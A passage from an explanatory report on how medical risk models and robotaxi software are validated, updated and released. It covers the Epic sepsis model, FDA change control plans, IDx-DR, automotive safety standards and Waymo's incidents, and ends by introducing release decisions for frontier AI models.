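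Recalibration can also change which patients a fixed threshold selects. The original readmission model's sensitivity rose as the model aged. Updating the model restored its calibration and accuracy but reduced its sensitivity to below the starting level. The threshold therefore needs the same check after recalibration as it does for a new version.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

In 2018, Epic Systems, an American supplier of electronic health records, released a model that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis. It calculates a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes and sends an alert when the score passes the hospital's threshold. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. In tests by outside researchers, its AUC ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. One suspected reason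 is that the model used antibiotic orders as an input, so it could raise a patient's score after a doctor had already started treating an infection.

In the early months of the COVID-19 pandemic, patients' characteristics and symptoms changed abruptly. Davis and colleagues cite reports that alerts from a sepsis model rose by 43 percent and that the model was switched off for a time. This amounted to abstaining on every patient and relying on the staff's own judgement. No one could tell from the increase alone whether the threshold had failed, because alerts also rise when more patients are seriously ill. But staff still have to answer each alert, so a large rise can justify pausing a model before anyone knows the cause.

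Epic released a second version in 2022, based on boosted decision trees, which each hospital system can adjust to its own past patients. By August 2025, Epic reported that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the first version. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, all of which had adjusted it locally. For each system they found the score that would catch 60 percent of sepsis cases:

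| Health system | Visits with sepsis | Score that catches 60% | False alarms among patients without sepsis | Flagged patients who had sepsis | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 5.9% | 14 | 17% | 13% | 0.82 |
| Oregon | 7.1% | 29 | 12% | 26% | 0.85 |
| Emory (Georgia) | 3.7% | 37 | 6% | 25% | 0.90 |
| MetroHealth (Ohio) | 2.2% | 35 | 4% | 20% | 0.92 |

The new version outperformed the old one at every site, but no single threshold would have suited all four. Emory's threshold of 37 would have caught fewer than 60 percent of cases in Michigan, and Michigan's threshold of 14 would have produced more false alarms at Emory. Even with its own threshold, Michigan would have had nearly seven false alarms for every correct one.

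The 60 percent figure also excludes patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arriving, before a blood count was available, because the scores are unreliable that early. This removed 30 percent of sepsis cases in Michigan, so the alerts would have caught about 42 percent of all cases there. Wong and colleagues recommend that each hospital test the model on its own patients, plan how staff will deal with false alarms, and silence repeat alerts for a time after the first (they modelled eight hours). Silencing saves work but delays the next warning if staff wrongly dismiss the first.

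### When treatment changes the outcome

When alerts lead to effective treatment, an accurate risk model can appear inaccurate. Suppose a model correctly puts 1,000 patients at 20 percent risk and 9,000 at 5 percent. The hospital treats everyone above 15 percent, and treatment prevents half the events. Only 100 of the 1,000 treated patients then have the event, so the model appears to overestimate their risk twofold. Its AUC falls from 0.61 to 0.54 because treatment has brought the two groups' event rates closer together. If the hospital recalibrates the model on these outcomes, the estimated risk for the treated group drops to 10 percent, below the treatment threshold. The alerts stop, and events in that group rise back to 200.

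*Advanced cardiovascular risk prediction in the emergency department* raises the same concern about T-MACS, a model for emergency patients, because using it can change both the mix of patients and the relation between inputs and outcomes. Using a model can also make it look more accurate than it is. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if staff had taken a culture and given antibiotics and the patient had signs of organ failure. An alert that prompts a doctor to take a culture and give antibiotics therefore makes the patient more likely to be counted as having sepsis, and the alert more likely to be counted as correct. Sepsis rates stayed close to their past levels after the second version arrived, which is evidence against a large effect, but the first version had already been sending alerts at all four systems.

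Whether to recalibrate depends on how the probability will be used. Someone deciding whether to have heart surgery needs to know the risk under current care, so when better care lowers deaths, EuroSCORE's estimates should fall too. An alert used to choose who gets treatment should be based on the risk without that treatment, which nobody observes in the patients who are treated.

A hospital can run a model silently before release, as the British breast-screening researchers did, but the model can influence care once staff start to see its results. Wong and colleagues kept calculating the old sepsis score silently after the new alerts began, but those alerts could affect the care of the patients used to evaluate both versions. They also tested the scores against the first sign that staff suspected sepsis, such as an order for antibiotics or a culture. The AUCs fell only slightly, to between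 0.80 and 0.90. This shows that the model could warn staff before they acted, but AUCs do not measure whether its stated risks were accurate.

Jenkins and colleagues propose checking each prediction against its outcome as patients arrive, though they say the method needs more research in medicine. This would reveal a change sooner but could not show whether treatment had succeeded or the model's calibration had failed. A model can instead include treatment as an input and estimate the risk with and without it. That requires records of why some patients got treatment and others did not, but doctors often act on signs they do not record.

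Withholding a random share of alerts would provide the missing comparison, but some patients would miss treatment that would have helped them. If the hospital in the example withheld 5 percent of its 1,000 alerts, about 10 of those 50 patients would have the event, and treatment would have prevented five of those events. The result would still be compatible with a true risk anywhere from 10 to 34 percent, so it could barely distinguish the correct estimate of 20 percent from the misleading estimate of 10 percent.

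## What medical device and automotive rules require

Clinical records show why risk models need updating, but a company that sells such a model may need a regulator's permission to change it. Companies that run driverless cars also change their software, and several standards describe how they should justify each version. The guidance and standards in both fields record what regulators and engineers accept as good practice, but they do not show that the practice prevents harm. For example, the American guidance on changing medical software illustrates its advice with six hypothetical devices.

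A rule can set a numeric limit or leave the number to the developer. It can also permit abstention and name a revision trigger.

### Permission for future changes

In the United States, a manufacturer generally has to apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan lets it get permission for several future changes in one application. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains what a plan should contain. The agency issued this final guidance on 4 December 2024, after a draft in April 2023. A later edition followed on 18 August 2025, according to the National Law Review, and FDA's summary of it lists the same three parts:

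- The description of modifications lists each planned change, the reason for it and how often the manufacturer expects to make it. A manufacturer might retrain a model to reduce false alarms, accept images from more cameras or adapt the software to one hospital. Every change has to stay within the device's intended use.
- The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it. It includes the pass criteria and the statistical tests.
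- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change on its own, then considers how the changes affect one another and what they add up to.

Plans are optional, as FDA officials told manufacturers in the webinar *Final Guidance* (2025). A manufacturer without one can still apply for each change separately.

One of the hypothetical devices monitors intensive-care patients and sounds an alarm when one becomes unstable. Its manufacturer wants to retrain the model to reduce false alarms. Under the plan, the false-alarm rate must fall by a statistically significant amount, and sensitivity must stay within a set margin of the original device's. The guidance uses letters instead of numbers for the baseline and the margin, and says a real plan should include specific criteria whenever possible. So the manufacturer chooses the numbers, and the FDA reviews them before the plan takes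 effect.

If the baseline is 90 percent and the margin is two percentage points, the manufacturer has to show that the new version's sensitivity is above 88 percent. By the approximation used earlier for drift alarms, a version whose sensitivity is still 90 percent would need about 1,550 episodes of instability to have an 80 percent chance of passing at the 5 percent significance level. A narrow margin protects patients better but can make an update very slow to approve.

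The FDA recommends comparing each new version with both the original device and the latest version. The comparison with the original limits bio-creep, because no version can pass if it is clearly worse than the original by more than the margin. This comparison does not protect later improvements. If the second version raised sensitivity from 90 to 95 percent, ten further updates could each lose half a point, bringing it back to 90, and all pass both comparisons. Feng and colleagues' stricter policies avoid this by comparing each candidate with every version approved so far.

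The guidance also asks how the manufacturer will avoid learning from test data it reuses, and how it will check that a gain in sensitivity does not hide an unacceptable loss of specificity. It does not prescribe a method for either.

### Changes that fail or fall outside the plan

If a new version fails its criteria and the manufacturer cannot resolve the failure, the manufacturer should record the failure and not release the change. The manufacturer may repeat the test if an investigation shows that the cause was unrelated to the plan. This is reasonable when, for example, a laboratory has mixed up the test images. But each repeat gives a poor version another chance to pass by luck, so a careful plan would limit repeats.

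A manufacturer can also decide not to make a change that the plan permits. The FDA does not count this as a deviation, so the manufacturer can withhold a new version until it has more evidence. The old version stays in use in the meantime, which is safe only if it still works. If the manufacturer was retraining because of drift, a failed update leaves patients with the drifted model.

A change outside the plan usually needs a new application. This would apply to the intensive care monitor if retraining let it predict instability before it starts and the manufacturer wanted to advertise that ability. The plan's tests only covered detecting instability after it starts.

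A planned change can also need a new application if the manufacturer does not follow the protocol. In another of the FDA's examples, a manufacturer retrains software that recommends ventilator settings, as planned, but has to use a different reference standard for the correct answers. Even if the pass criteria stay the same, they now measure something different, as they would if a new clinical guideline redefined a diagnosis.

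An authorised plan has legal force, although the guidance is not binding. Deviating from the plan generally makes a device "adulterated and misbranded" under American law, and the FDA can respond with seizure or a court injunction.

The FDA is less specific about what should trigger a revision. The protocol should state what will prompt retraining, such as a certain amount of new data, a fixed date or observed drift, but the manufacturer decides how much drift warrants it. The FDA also asks whether the manufacturer will monitor performance in use and whether it has criteria for returning to an earlier version. A manufacturer that does not plan to monitor should explain why monitoring is unnecessary.

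In September 2025 the FDA asked for public comments on how to measure the performance of AI-enabled devices in use, including what should trigger a reassessment. The request does not create new duties for manufacturers.

The hypothetical clinic needed an agreement, before any drift occurred, about who would recalibrate its software and on which data. For a commercial model, a change control plan could serve as that agreement, and the FDA would be the outside party holding the manufacturer to it.

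### IDx-DR and its refusal to decide

Diabetes can damage the retina and eventually cause blindness. IDx-DR is software that detects this damage, known as diabetic retinopathy, in photographs from primary care clinics. The FDA authorised it in April 2018. Innolitics, a consultancy, reproduces the agency's decision summary in *IDx-DR*, which describes the trial behind the decision.

The trial had thresholds of 85.0 percent for sensitivity and 82.5 percent for specificity, and the software exceeded both. It detected 173 of the 198 patients who had more than mild retinopathy, a sensitivity of 87.4 percent, and its specificity was 89.5 percent.

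The 95 percent confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 81.9 to 92.9 percent, so the true sensitivity could have been below the 85 percent threshold. The software would have failed a rule that required the lower end of the interval to exceed the threshold. A numeric limit is incomplete unless it specifies whether the observed figure or a statistical bound has to meet it.

The software reports that it has detected retinopathy, that it has not, or that the image quality is too poor to give a result. If the quality is too poor, it advises the operator on taking better photographs. The trial's operators had never photographed eyes before and had four hours of training. If there is still no result, the clinic has to test the patient again or refer them to an eye specialist.

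Of the 892 patients who completed the trial's procedures, 40 had images that the expert readers could not grade. Another 33 had no usable result from the software, because of insufficient image quality or missing output. The software therefore gave a result for 819 of the 852 patients with an expert grade, a coverage of 96.1 percent.

The accuracy figures leave out the other 33. Suppose eight of them had retinopathy, about the same share as among the 819, and the clinics referred all 33 to a specialist. Counting every referral as a positive would raise sensitivity to 87.9 percent and lower specificity to 86.1 percent, both still above their thresholds.

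The true share with retinopathy may have been higher than this. According to the device's warnings, a patient may have sight-threatening retinopathy or a cataract if the software gives no result even after drops have widened the pupils. Because an abstention can be a sign of disease, a clinic that treated it as a technical fault and sent the patient home would lose much of the benefit of abstention.

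The FDA limited the software to one model of camera and to adults with diabetes but no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. These limits guard against some kinds of drift by excluding unfamiliar cameras and patients. The authorisation also required a protocol stating how large a change to the device would need a new application. The protocol covers only changes the manufacturer makes, so it would not detect a change in the patients or in how operators use the camera.

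The manufacturer later compared version 2.3 with version 2.0 on 850 participants from the original trial, according to Innolitics's entry on the FDA's 2022 decision. Sensitivity rose from 87.37 to 87.69 percent and specificity from 89.53 to 90.07 percent. But the share of participants who got a result fell from 96.35 to 95.18 percent, which means the newer version abstained on about ten more people. Leaving out ten difficult cases could explain gains this small. Reusing the original participants allowed a fair comparison between versions, but it could not show whether anything had changed in clinics since the trial.

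### Three standards for automated driving

Standards for driverless cars mostly require the developer to argue that the car is safe, without setting the accuracy it has to reach.

ISO 21448, an international standard from 2022, covers dangers that arise when nothing in the car has broken, such as when a camera cannot distinguish a pedestrian against low sun. The developer defines an acceptance criterion, the level of risk considered reasonable, and a validation target, the amount of evidence needed to show that the car meets that criterion. The criterion could be a maximum number of collisions per hour, and the target a number of test hours without a collision. Favarò and colleagues point out that criteria can also be qualitative.

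The standard also sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. Testing should uncover unknown hazards. The developer can then redesign the car to handle them or restrict where and when people can use it.

UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, requires a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is acceptably safe. Safety performance indicators set limits on the measurements that support the safety case's claims, including measurements from the road. For example, a developer might claim that its car brakes hard without reason no more than once in 10,000 miles. If the measured rate exceeds this, the claim no longer holds, and the developer has to correct the car or the argument.

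Chance can also push a measurement over its limit. A fleet with a true rate of one event per 10,000 miles would average ten events in 100,000 miles, but would have 15 or more about 8 percent of the time. A developer that checks many indicators every month will see such breaches often, so it needs tests that account for repeated checking.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adds requirements for machine learning to the general automotive safety standards. Engineers can check ordinary software against a specification, but a trained model also depends on its training data, so the document treats datasets as safety-relevant products with their own requirements, checks and maintenance. It also covers the safety argument for the model and measures to take once the car is in use, when road conditions may no longer match the training data.

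| Standard | Numeric limit | Abstention | Revision trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | The developer chooses it | Restricted use can reduce a known risk | New hazards found in use |
| UL 4600 | The developer chooses it and defends it in the safety case | The safety case has to cover what the car does outside its permitted conditions | A breached indicator or a change to the vehicle |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | The developer derives it from the vehicle's safety requirements | Other parts of the car can reject or override the model's output | Evidence that the model or its data no longer meet the requirements |

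European Union Regulation 2022/1426 leaves the acceptance criteria to the manufacturer but suggests, as an example, one death per 10 million hours of operation. At an average speed of 25 miles per hour, that would be 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles.

### Waymo's twelve criteria

Waymo's release procedure is a detailed example of how a developer can fill the gaps these standards leave. The company reviews each new version against twelve criteria:

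| Criterion | What the reviewers assess | Main kind of limit |
|---|---|---|
| System safety | Causes of each hazard, their probability and the worst plausible harm | Risk targets and share of analyses completed |
| Cybersecurity | How easily an attacker could exploit a weakness, and with what result | Risk rating |
| Verification and validation | Whether each requirement has passed its tests | Pass or fail, then a risk rating for what has not passed |
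| Collision avoidance testing | Responses to dangerous actions by other road users | Minimum score for each group of scenarios |
| Predicted collision risk | Collisions per million miles, by severity | Comparison with a human rate |
| Impeded progress | Improper stops, strandings and slow driving | Target rates |
| Rules of the road | Compliance in tests and on the road | Minimum scores and target rates |
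| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists | Judgement against several targets |
| High-severity assessment | Scenarios that could cause serious injury | Minimum coverage, and judgement about unknown scenarios |
| Conservative severity estimates | Software faults, rated by the worst plausible harm | Share of faults dealt with |
| Risk management | Gaps between intended and expected behaviour | Number of open issues, with deadlines |
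| Field safety | Hazards that appear in service | Judgement |

The most clearly numeric criteria are collision avoidance, predicted collisions, impeded progress and compliance with road rules. Other numbers in the table measure the work of Waymo's staff. For example, the staff may have dealt with every reported fault but failed to find others.

Waymo evaluates collision avoidance by comparing the car with a model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the road. It grades scenarios in groups, and each scenario counts for or against the car depending on whether the car does better or worse than the model driver. A group can therefore pass even if the car does worse in some scenarios.

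The predicted collision rate combines real collisions with simulated ones, in which Waymo calculates what could have happened in events that did not end in a crash. Like the risk estimates in the clinical models, this estimate can drift. If other drivers start to behave differently around driverless cars, a simulation based on their old behaviour could give the wrong rate.

Senior staff at Waymo judge the twelve results together rather than adding them into one score. Favarò and colleagues argue that nobody can yet combine such different kinds of risk into a single total. But one event has been enough to block a release or restrict a service already in use. Waymo usually treats new criteria as background information at first and adds them to the formal review only after testing them.

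Three groups take part in the decision:

1. Each criterion has an owner, who recommends targets and writes a report on the new version.
2. A steering committee of senior technical and managerial staff reviews the reports and recommends whether to approve the version.
3. A safety board approves the targets and makes the final decision, including how many miles the fleet may drive and where.

A separate team writes the safety case, and another internal reviewer checks that team's work. All these people belong to the company.

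This procedure guards against some of the pressure to relax a limit, because the board approves the targets before it sees the results. The board has more freedom in how it combines the results. If a version narrowly misses one target and easily beats another, the board has to decide then how much the miss matters. Outsiders cannot check the decision because the targets are private, whereas anyone can compare IDx-DR's sensitivity of 87.4 percent with its threshold of 85 percent. The journal version of the paper, which Favarò and colleagues published in January 2026, keeps the same twelve criteria.

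Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* explains that the company does the same kind of review before safety-relevant software updates, new service areas and new vehicle types, then tests its predictions against later driving data. During a phased rollout, staff compare the new version's performance with those predictions and can suspend all or part of the service if they find a serious hazard. They use what they learn to improve later versions. These are revision triggers in a broad sense, but Waymo has not published how far collisions would have to exceed the prediction before it withdrew a version.

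### Operating limits and safe stops

A driverless car's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which it may drive, such as certain roads, speeds and weather. Setting this domain is a form of abstention, since the safety board can approve a version for clear weather and withhold a decision on fog. The board can also allow fewer miles in a city whose weather makes the risk harder to predict.

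Like the rule that keeps mammograms with breast implants away from Google's software, a limit on operating conditions does not depend on the model's confidence. A limit that bars driving in fog can keep a car off the road even when its model is confident and wrong, as long as something other than the model reliably detects the fog. But such limits cover only the dangers that someone thought to list.

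Operating limits also affect comparisons with human drivers. Suppose people have 3 crashes per million miles in good weather and 13 in bad weather, and do a tenth of their driving in bad weather, so their overall rate is 4. A fleet that drives only in good weather and has 3.5 crashes per million miles would look safer than people, even though people crash less often in good weather. Waymo's criteria require an "appropriately adjusted" human benchmark for this reason.

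A safe stop is abstention on a single output. Selective risk would not count what happens after the car stops, but Waymo counts the estimated effect of improper stops on collisions and the delay to other vehicles.

Targets for stops have to distinguish improper stops from necessary ones. Otherwise, a developer could meet them by making the car continue when it should stop, just as the clinic could shorten its queue by clearing riskier patients without review.

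### How many miles show that a car is safe

Death rates are the most obvious way to compare driverless cars with human drivers, but deaths are so rare that the comparison takes an enormous amount of driving. In 2013 the United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million vehicle miles. Suppose a company wants to show, with 95 percent confidence, that its fleet's rate is no higher. It can use the same calculation as the clinic with 299 error-free cases, treating each mile as a case. If the fleet has had no deaths, the number of miles *n* has to satisfy

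(1 − 1.09 ÷ 100,000,000)^*n* = 0.05

With no deaths, the required distance is about 275 million miles, which would take a fleet driving 2 million miles a week more than two and a half years. The requirement would rise to about 435 million miles with one death and about 578 million with two.

Even a safe fleet could easily fail this test. The chance of driving 275 million miles without a death depends on the fleet's true rate:

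| True death rate | Chance of no deaths in 275 million miles |
|---|---|
| Same as human drivers | 5% |
| Half the human rate | 22% |
| One-tenth of the human rate | 74% |

To have an 80 percent chance of passing, a fleet with half the human death rate would need a test that covered about 1.8 billion miles and allowed up to 12 deaths.

The calculation assumes that every mile carries the same risk and that deaths are independent. One crash can kill several people, so counting fatal crashes would fit the independence assumption better than counting deaths. The national rate also covers motorways, drunk drivers and old cars, so it is a poor benchmark for new cars on city streets.

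Companies can learn faster from less serious events. About 3 million miles without an event can show that the rate is no higher than one per million miles. But using minor collisions to estimate deaths assumes that the two rates rise and fall together. A version with fewer minor collisions in car parks could still be worse at detecting pedestrians on fast roads.

### What a software update does to earlier miles

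The 275 million miles are evidence about the software that drove them. If the company releases a new version every eight weeks, each version drives only 16 million miles. On their own, 16 million miles without a death rule out only rates above 18.7 deaths per 100 million miles, about 17 times the human rate.

Discarding all earlier miles after every update would be too strict, since most updates leave most of the car's behaviour unchanged. But counting every earlier mile in full assumes that the update did not affect the risk of death, which is what the company needs to find out. Deaths are so rare that even a small change in behaviour can greatly affect the death rate. Suppose a car has the same death rate as human drivers, and an update changes what it does in one mile out of 10,000. One extra death in every 9,200 of those affected miles would double the car's overall death rate.

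Waymo combines tests of the new version with data from earlier versions that are still "behaviorally relevant", and gives the older data more or less weight depending on how much has changed. This is sensible, but part of the safety claim then rests on the company's judgement about which earlier miles are relevant, rather than on the mileage itself.

A company can support that judgement by running both versions on the same recorded situations and studying the ones where they act differently, as Balachandran does with models that classify cases. Driving systems are harder to compare this way because the car's actions affect what happens next. If the new version brakes earlier, the recording no longer shows how the driver behind would respond, so the company has to simulate the response, and the comparison depends on how accurate that simulation is.

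A phased rollout gives direct evidence about the new version, but at first only about common events. If the first 100,000 miles pass without a particular kind of collision, the company can rule out rates above about one per 33,000 miles.

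## Incident reports from robotaxi fleets

Two incidents in Waymo's fleet show how abstention and fixed rules can fail. During a power failure in San Francisco, cars sent remote staff requests for help faster than the staff could answer them. In the other incident, a software update led cars to drive past stopped school buses when the law required them to wait.

### The San Francisco power failure

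On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it may proceed, and waits for the answer. This is abstention on a single output, with remote staff as the fallback.

Most of the times below come from Waymo's (2026) answers to the California Public Utilities Commission, one of two state agencies that issue robotaxi permits. The others come from Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026), which draws on the mayor's text messages.

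| Time (approximate) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | The first signals go dark, and the cars cope for several hours |
| 3:00 pm | Waymo starts returning some cars to depots because its own facilities have lost power |
| 4:00 pm | Waymo tells a newspaper that its service is still running |
| 5:00 pm | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal, and replies slow down |
| 5:46 pm | The mayor tells Waymo's chief executive that a car is blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire |
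| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends the service |
| 8:24 pm | The chief executive tells the mayor that all the reported locations are clear |

The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Between noon and 11 pm, 829 cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. Some of these stops had causes other than the dark signals, such as ordinary congestion, so 1,593 divided by 7,000 is not the failure rate at those signals.

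In more than 96 percent of the stops during San Francisco's December power outage, the Waymo car resumed driving by itself. People had to retrieve the rest. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that city officials counted more than 60 such cars. Waymo knew of only two that emergency crews had moved, but the head of the city's emergency department said her responders had moved many. Her staff called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times, and one caller spent 53 minutes on hold, according to The Voice of San Francisco.

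Waymo says the spike in requests created a backlog, which delayed replies and left some cars standing at junctions. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) points out that the outage also knocked out mobile phone networks. This could have cut some cars off from the remote staff, but Waymo does not mention it as a cause.

Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed and called the incident an "operational management failure". The 7,000 crossings partly support his view, but the software also determined when a car requested help, and Waymo's remedy included changing the software.

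### When every car asks at once

A fallback can quickly run out of capacity, as an invented example shows. Suppose staff can clear 20 requests for help a minute, and 800 cars each meet a dark traffic signal every five minutes, which makes 160 encounters a minute. The staff fall behind if the cars request help in more than 12.5 percent of encounters. At 10 percent, 16 requests arrive each minute and the staff keep up. At 30 percent, 48 arrive and the backlog grows by 28 a minute.

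The backlog grows more slowly as more cars stop, because a waiting car does not reach the next signal. After ten minutes, about 210 cars would be waiting. The number would level off at about 467, when the 333 cars still moving send only 20 requests a minute. A new request would then wait about 23 minutes for an answer. These figures leave out cars stuck behind other cars, but some robotaxis in San Francisco did block each other. Stanford CIS, a research centre on internet law, suggests that staff may need to free certain cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent.

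On an ordinary day, robotaxis request help for mostly unrelated reasons. If a fleet averaged eight independent requests a minute, chance alone would almost never produce 48 in one minute. A blackout raises uncertainty for many cars at once, so their requests arrive together and staffing for average demand offers little protection. Waymo's release criteria include target rates for stranded cars, but an average over millions of miles can also hide a single evening when many cars were stranded.

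The loss from abstaining also changes. In the invented clinic, each review added 2 units of loss, however many patients the clinic referred. In a blackout, each request lengthens the wait for the cars behind it in the queue, so a car should request help only when its uncertainty is higher than usual. To avoid a backlog in the example, the cars would have to cross 28 more signals a minute without requesting help. Doubling the staff instead would cut the number of waiting cars from 467 to 133. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, wants the government to require backup remote staff for emergencies, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026).

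The real fleet met dark signals much less often than the invented one, which would cross 7,000 of them in about 45 minutes. Even if all the real crossings took place in the six hours before the suspension, they averaged only about 19 a minute. Waymo has about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. It has not published how many requests they received that evening or how long each took, so outsiders cannot tell how much extra capacity would have been enough.

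### Removing the question

Waymo introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution when it had fewer cars on the road, and says they worked in smaller outages. After the blackout, it added a way to mark a region as without power, so that cars there can cross intersections with dark signals without requesting confirmation. It also added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals.

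Letting cars cross without staff confirmation shortens the queue but removes a safety check. The value of that check depends on how often staff told a car not to go, and how often the car would otherwise have crossed dangerously. Waymo has published neither figure. Videos show the blocked streets, but incident reports don't record any collisions that waiting prevented. The reports therefore cannot show whether requiring confirmation did more harm than good, even on the night it blocked the streets.

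Waymo could have acted on earlier warnings. Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage* reports that city officials had documented dozens of cases of driverless cars stopping and blocking traffic before the state approved Waymo's commercial service in August 2023. These cases showed that stopped cars could obstruct emergency crews, but not that hundreds might stop on the same evening. Testing the remote staff under a simulated blackout could have revealed that risk.

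The earliest possible trigger on the day was the number of dark traffic signals. Waymo could have reduced the fleet in the early afternoon, while the cars could still handle the outage. Passengers would have lost rides, perhaps unnecessarily if power had returned quickly, but the electricity company's estimates of when it would return proved too optimistic. The rise in requests at about 5 pm was a clearer warning, but Waymo took almost another hour to suspend the service. In the invented example, about 120 cars would be waiting after five minutes, so an alert helps only if someone can act on it almost immediately.

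Cars remain on the road after a fleet stops taking new trips. Waymo let passengers finish their journeys, and empty cars still had to cross unlit traffic lights to reach a depot or find somewhere to park. An operator therefore has to suspend service while its staff still have spare capacity.

Regulators have added little to the public account. Waymo at first refused to give the commission the number of stops, claiming it was confidential, but released it three weeks later. The commission and California's Department of Motor Vehicles said they were looking into the incident, but neither appears to have published a finding on its cause. Koopman argued that regulators should demand proof that the cars could handle an earthquake.

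In November 2026, another event affected many cars at once. Campbell (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* that Waymo suspended its Bay Area service during a storm, but only after several cars had become stuck at flooded streets and caused traffic jams. A limit on the total number of cars waiting for help would apply whatever had stopped them, whereas marking a region as having no power would not help with a flood.

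### The school-bus recall

The school-bus problem began with a software release dated 20 August 2025, which changed how Waymo's cars predicted the behavior of other road users. Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus displaying its stop signals and to stay stopped. Waymo's software had a feature to keep its cars out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. After the release, the software could wrongly classify a car waiting for a school bus as being in the way and make it drive on.

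Waymo described this fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. Most of the dates below come from that report. The date the investigation began comes from NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), and the date of the letter from the school district in Austin, Texas, comes from The Washington Times.

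| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September | Waymo deploys the August release widely |
| 22 September | Waymo's monitoring records the first known case |
| 25 September | The first of 12 traffic citations that Waymo links to the fault |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation after media reports |
| 30 October | Waymo's field safety committee decides to deploy a fix outside the normal release schedule |
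| 5–17 November | Waymo updates all the affected cars |
| 20 November | Austin's school district alleges 19 illegal passings in a letter to Waymo |
| 2 December | Waymo's safety board decides to conduct a recall |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall, covering 3,067 vehicles |

Every affected car already had the software fix when the board met, so the recall did not prompt the change. Waymo's engineers had found the fault in October while investigating a rise in the rate at which its cars passed school buses. The board then reviewed information about the fault, including how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. Waymo has not published the rate for its cars or the one for human drivers. By the time the board met, Waymo had also received the Austin letter and was under federal investigation, so outsiders cannot tell how much each piece of evidence contributed to the recall decision.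 Waymo reported no collisions from the fault.

The event on 22 September was the first during use that could have triggered a review. Waymo took 38 days from then to approve the fix and another 18 to install it on every car. The delay is partly understandable, because engineers only later connected that event with the fault. But a rule requiring an immediate review whenever a car illegally passes a school bus would have applied even before the cause was known. Waymo could also have returned to the previous release, though that might have brought back problems the August release had solved.

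Replaying recorded school-bus stops with the old and new versions might have caught the fault before release. Tests limited to the changed prediction method could have missed its interaction with the existing feature for making way for priority vehicles.

Waymo could also have abstained by not operating in certain places or at certain times. Austin's school district asked it to stop operating near schools, and Waymo refused, according to CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas*. Waymo instead changed the software to prioritise waiting for a school bus over getting out of its way. A fixed rule is safer here than weighing the delay to the bus against the danger to a child, but the car still has to recognise the bus and its signals.

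### Violations after the fix

On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up pupils and prompted its remote staff to say whether the bus had active signals. The car had abstained as intended, but the fallback, a worker in Michigan, wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. There was no crash. The National Transportation Safety Board describes the incident in a preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

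This failure shows why a revision trigger should count harmful outcomes whatever their cause. Waymo's 12 citations came over 51 days, or about one every four days. If they occurred independently and the fix had changed nothing, the chance of going 13 days without another would be less than 5 percent. Two weeks without a citation could suggest that the original fault had become less common, though school holidays and late citations would weaken the evidence. But a count limited to that fault would leave out the wrong answer from Michigan, which exposed children to the same danger.

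In November 2026, NHTSA opened a further investigation, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the fix was adequate. The agency said most of the incidents happened after Waymo finished installing the fix, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

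The agency's statement does not mean that violations became more frequent. If there were 10 incidents in the two months before the fix and 15 in the four months after it, most would have happened after the fix even though the monthly rate had fallen by a quarter. Calculating the true rate requires the number of school buses the cars met in each period, which Waymo has not published. The number of reported violations also depends on whether buses have cameras to record passing vehicles, as the bus in the January incident did. A district without them would report fewer violations even if its roads were no safer. Five human drivers also passed that bus, but one stop is not enough to tell whether people or Waymo's cars do so more often.

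In November 2026, California barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways after several had entered active construction zones. Waymo then stopped using freeways across the United States and filed a recall while still working on the fix, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. By contrast, during the earlier problem with school buses, Waymo had kept driving near schools while it prepared and installed the fix.

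## Release decisions for frontier AI models

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose models of their time, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A robotaxi company can list the roads and weather conditions its cars may drive in, but people use frontier models for almost any task on a computer. The harms that worry developers most, such as large cyberattacks and help with biological weapons, are also too rare for developers to check risk estimates against actual outcomes. Developers therefore test what a model can do and use the results to decide which safeguards it needs before release.

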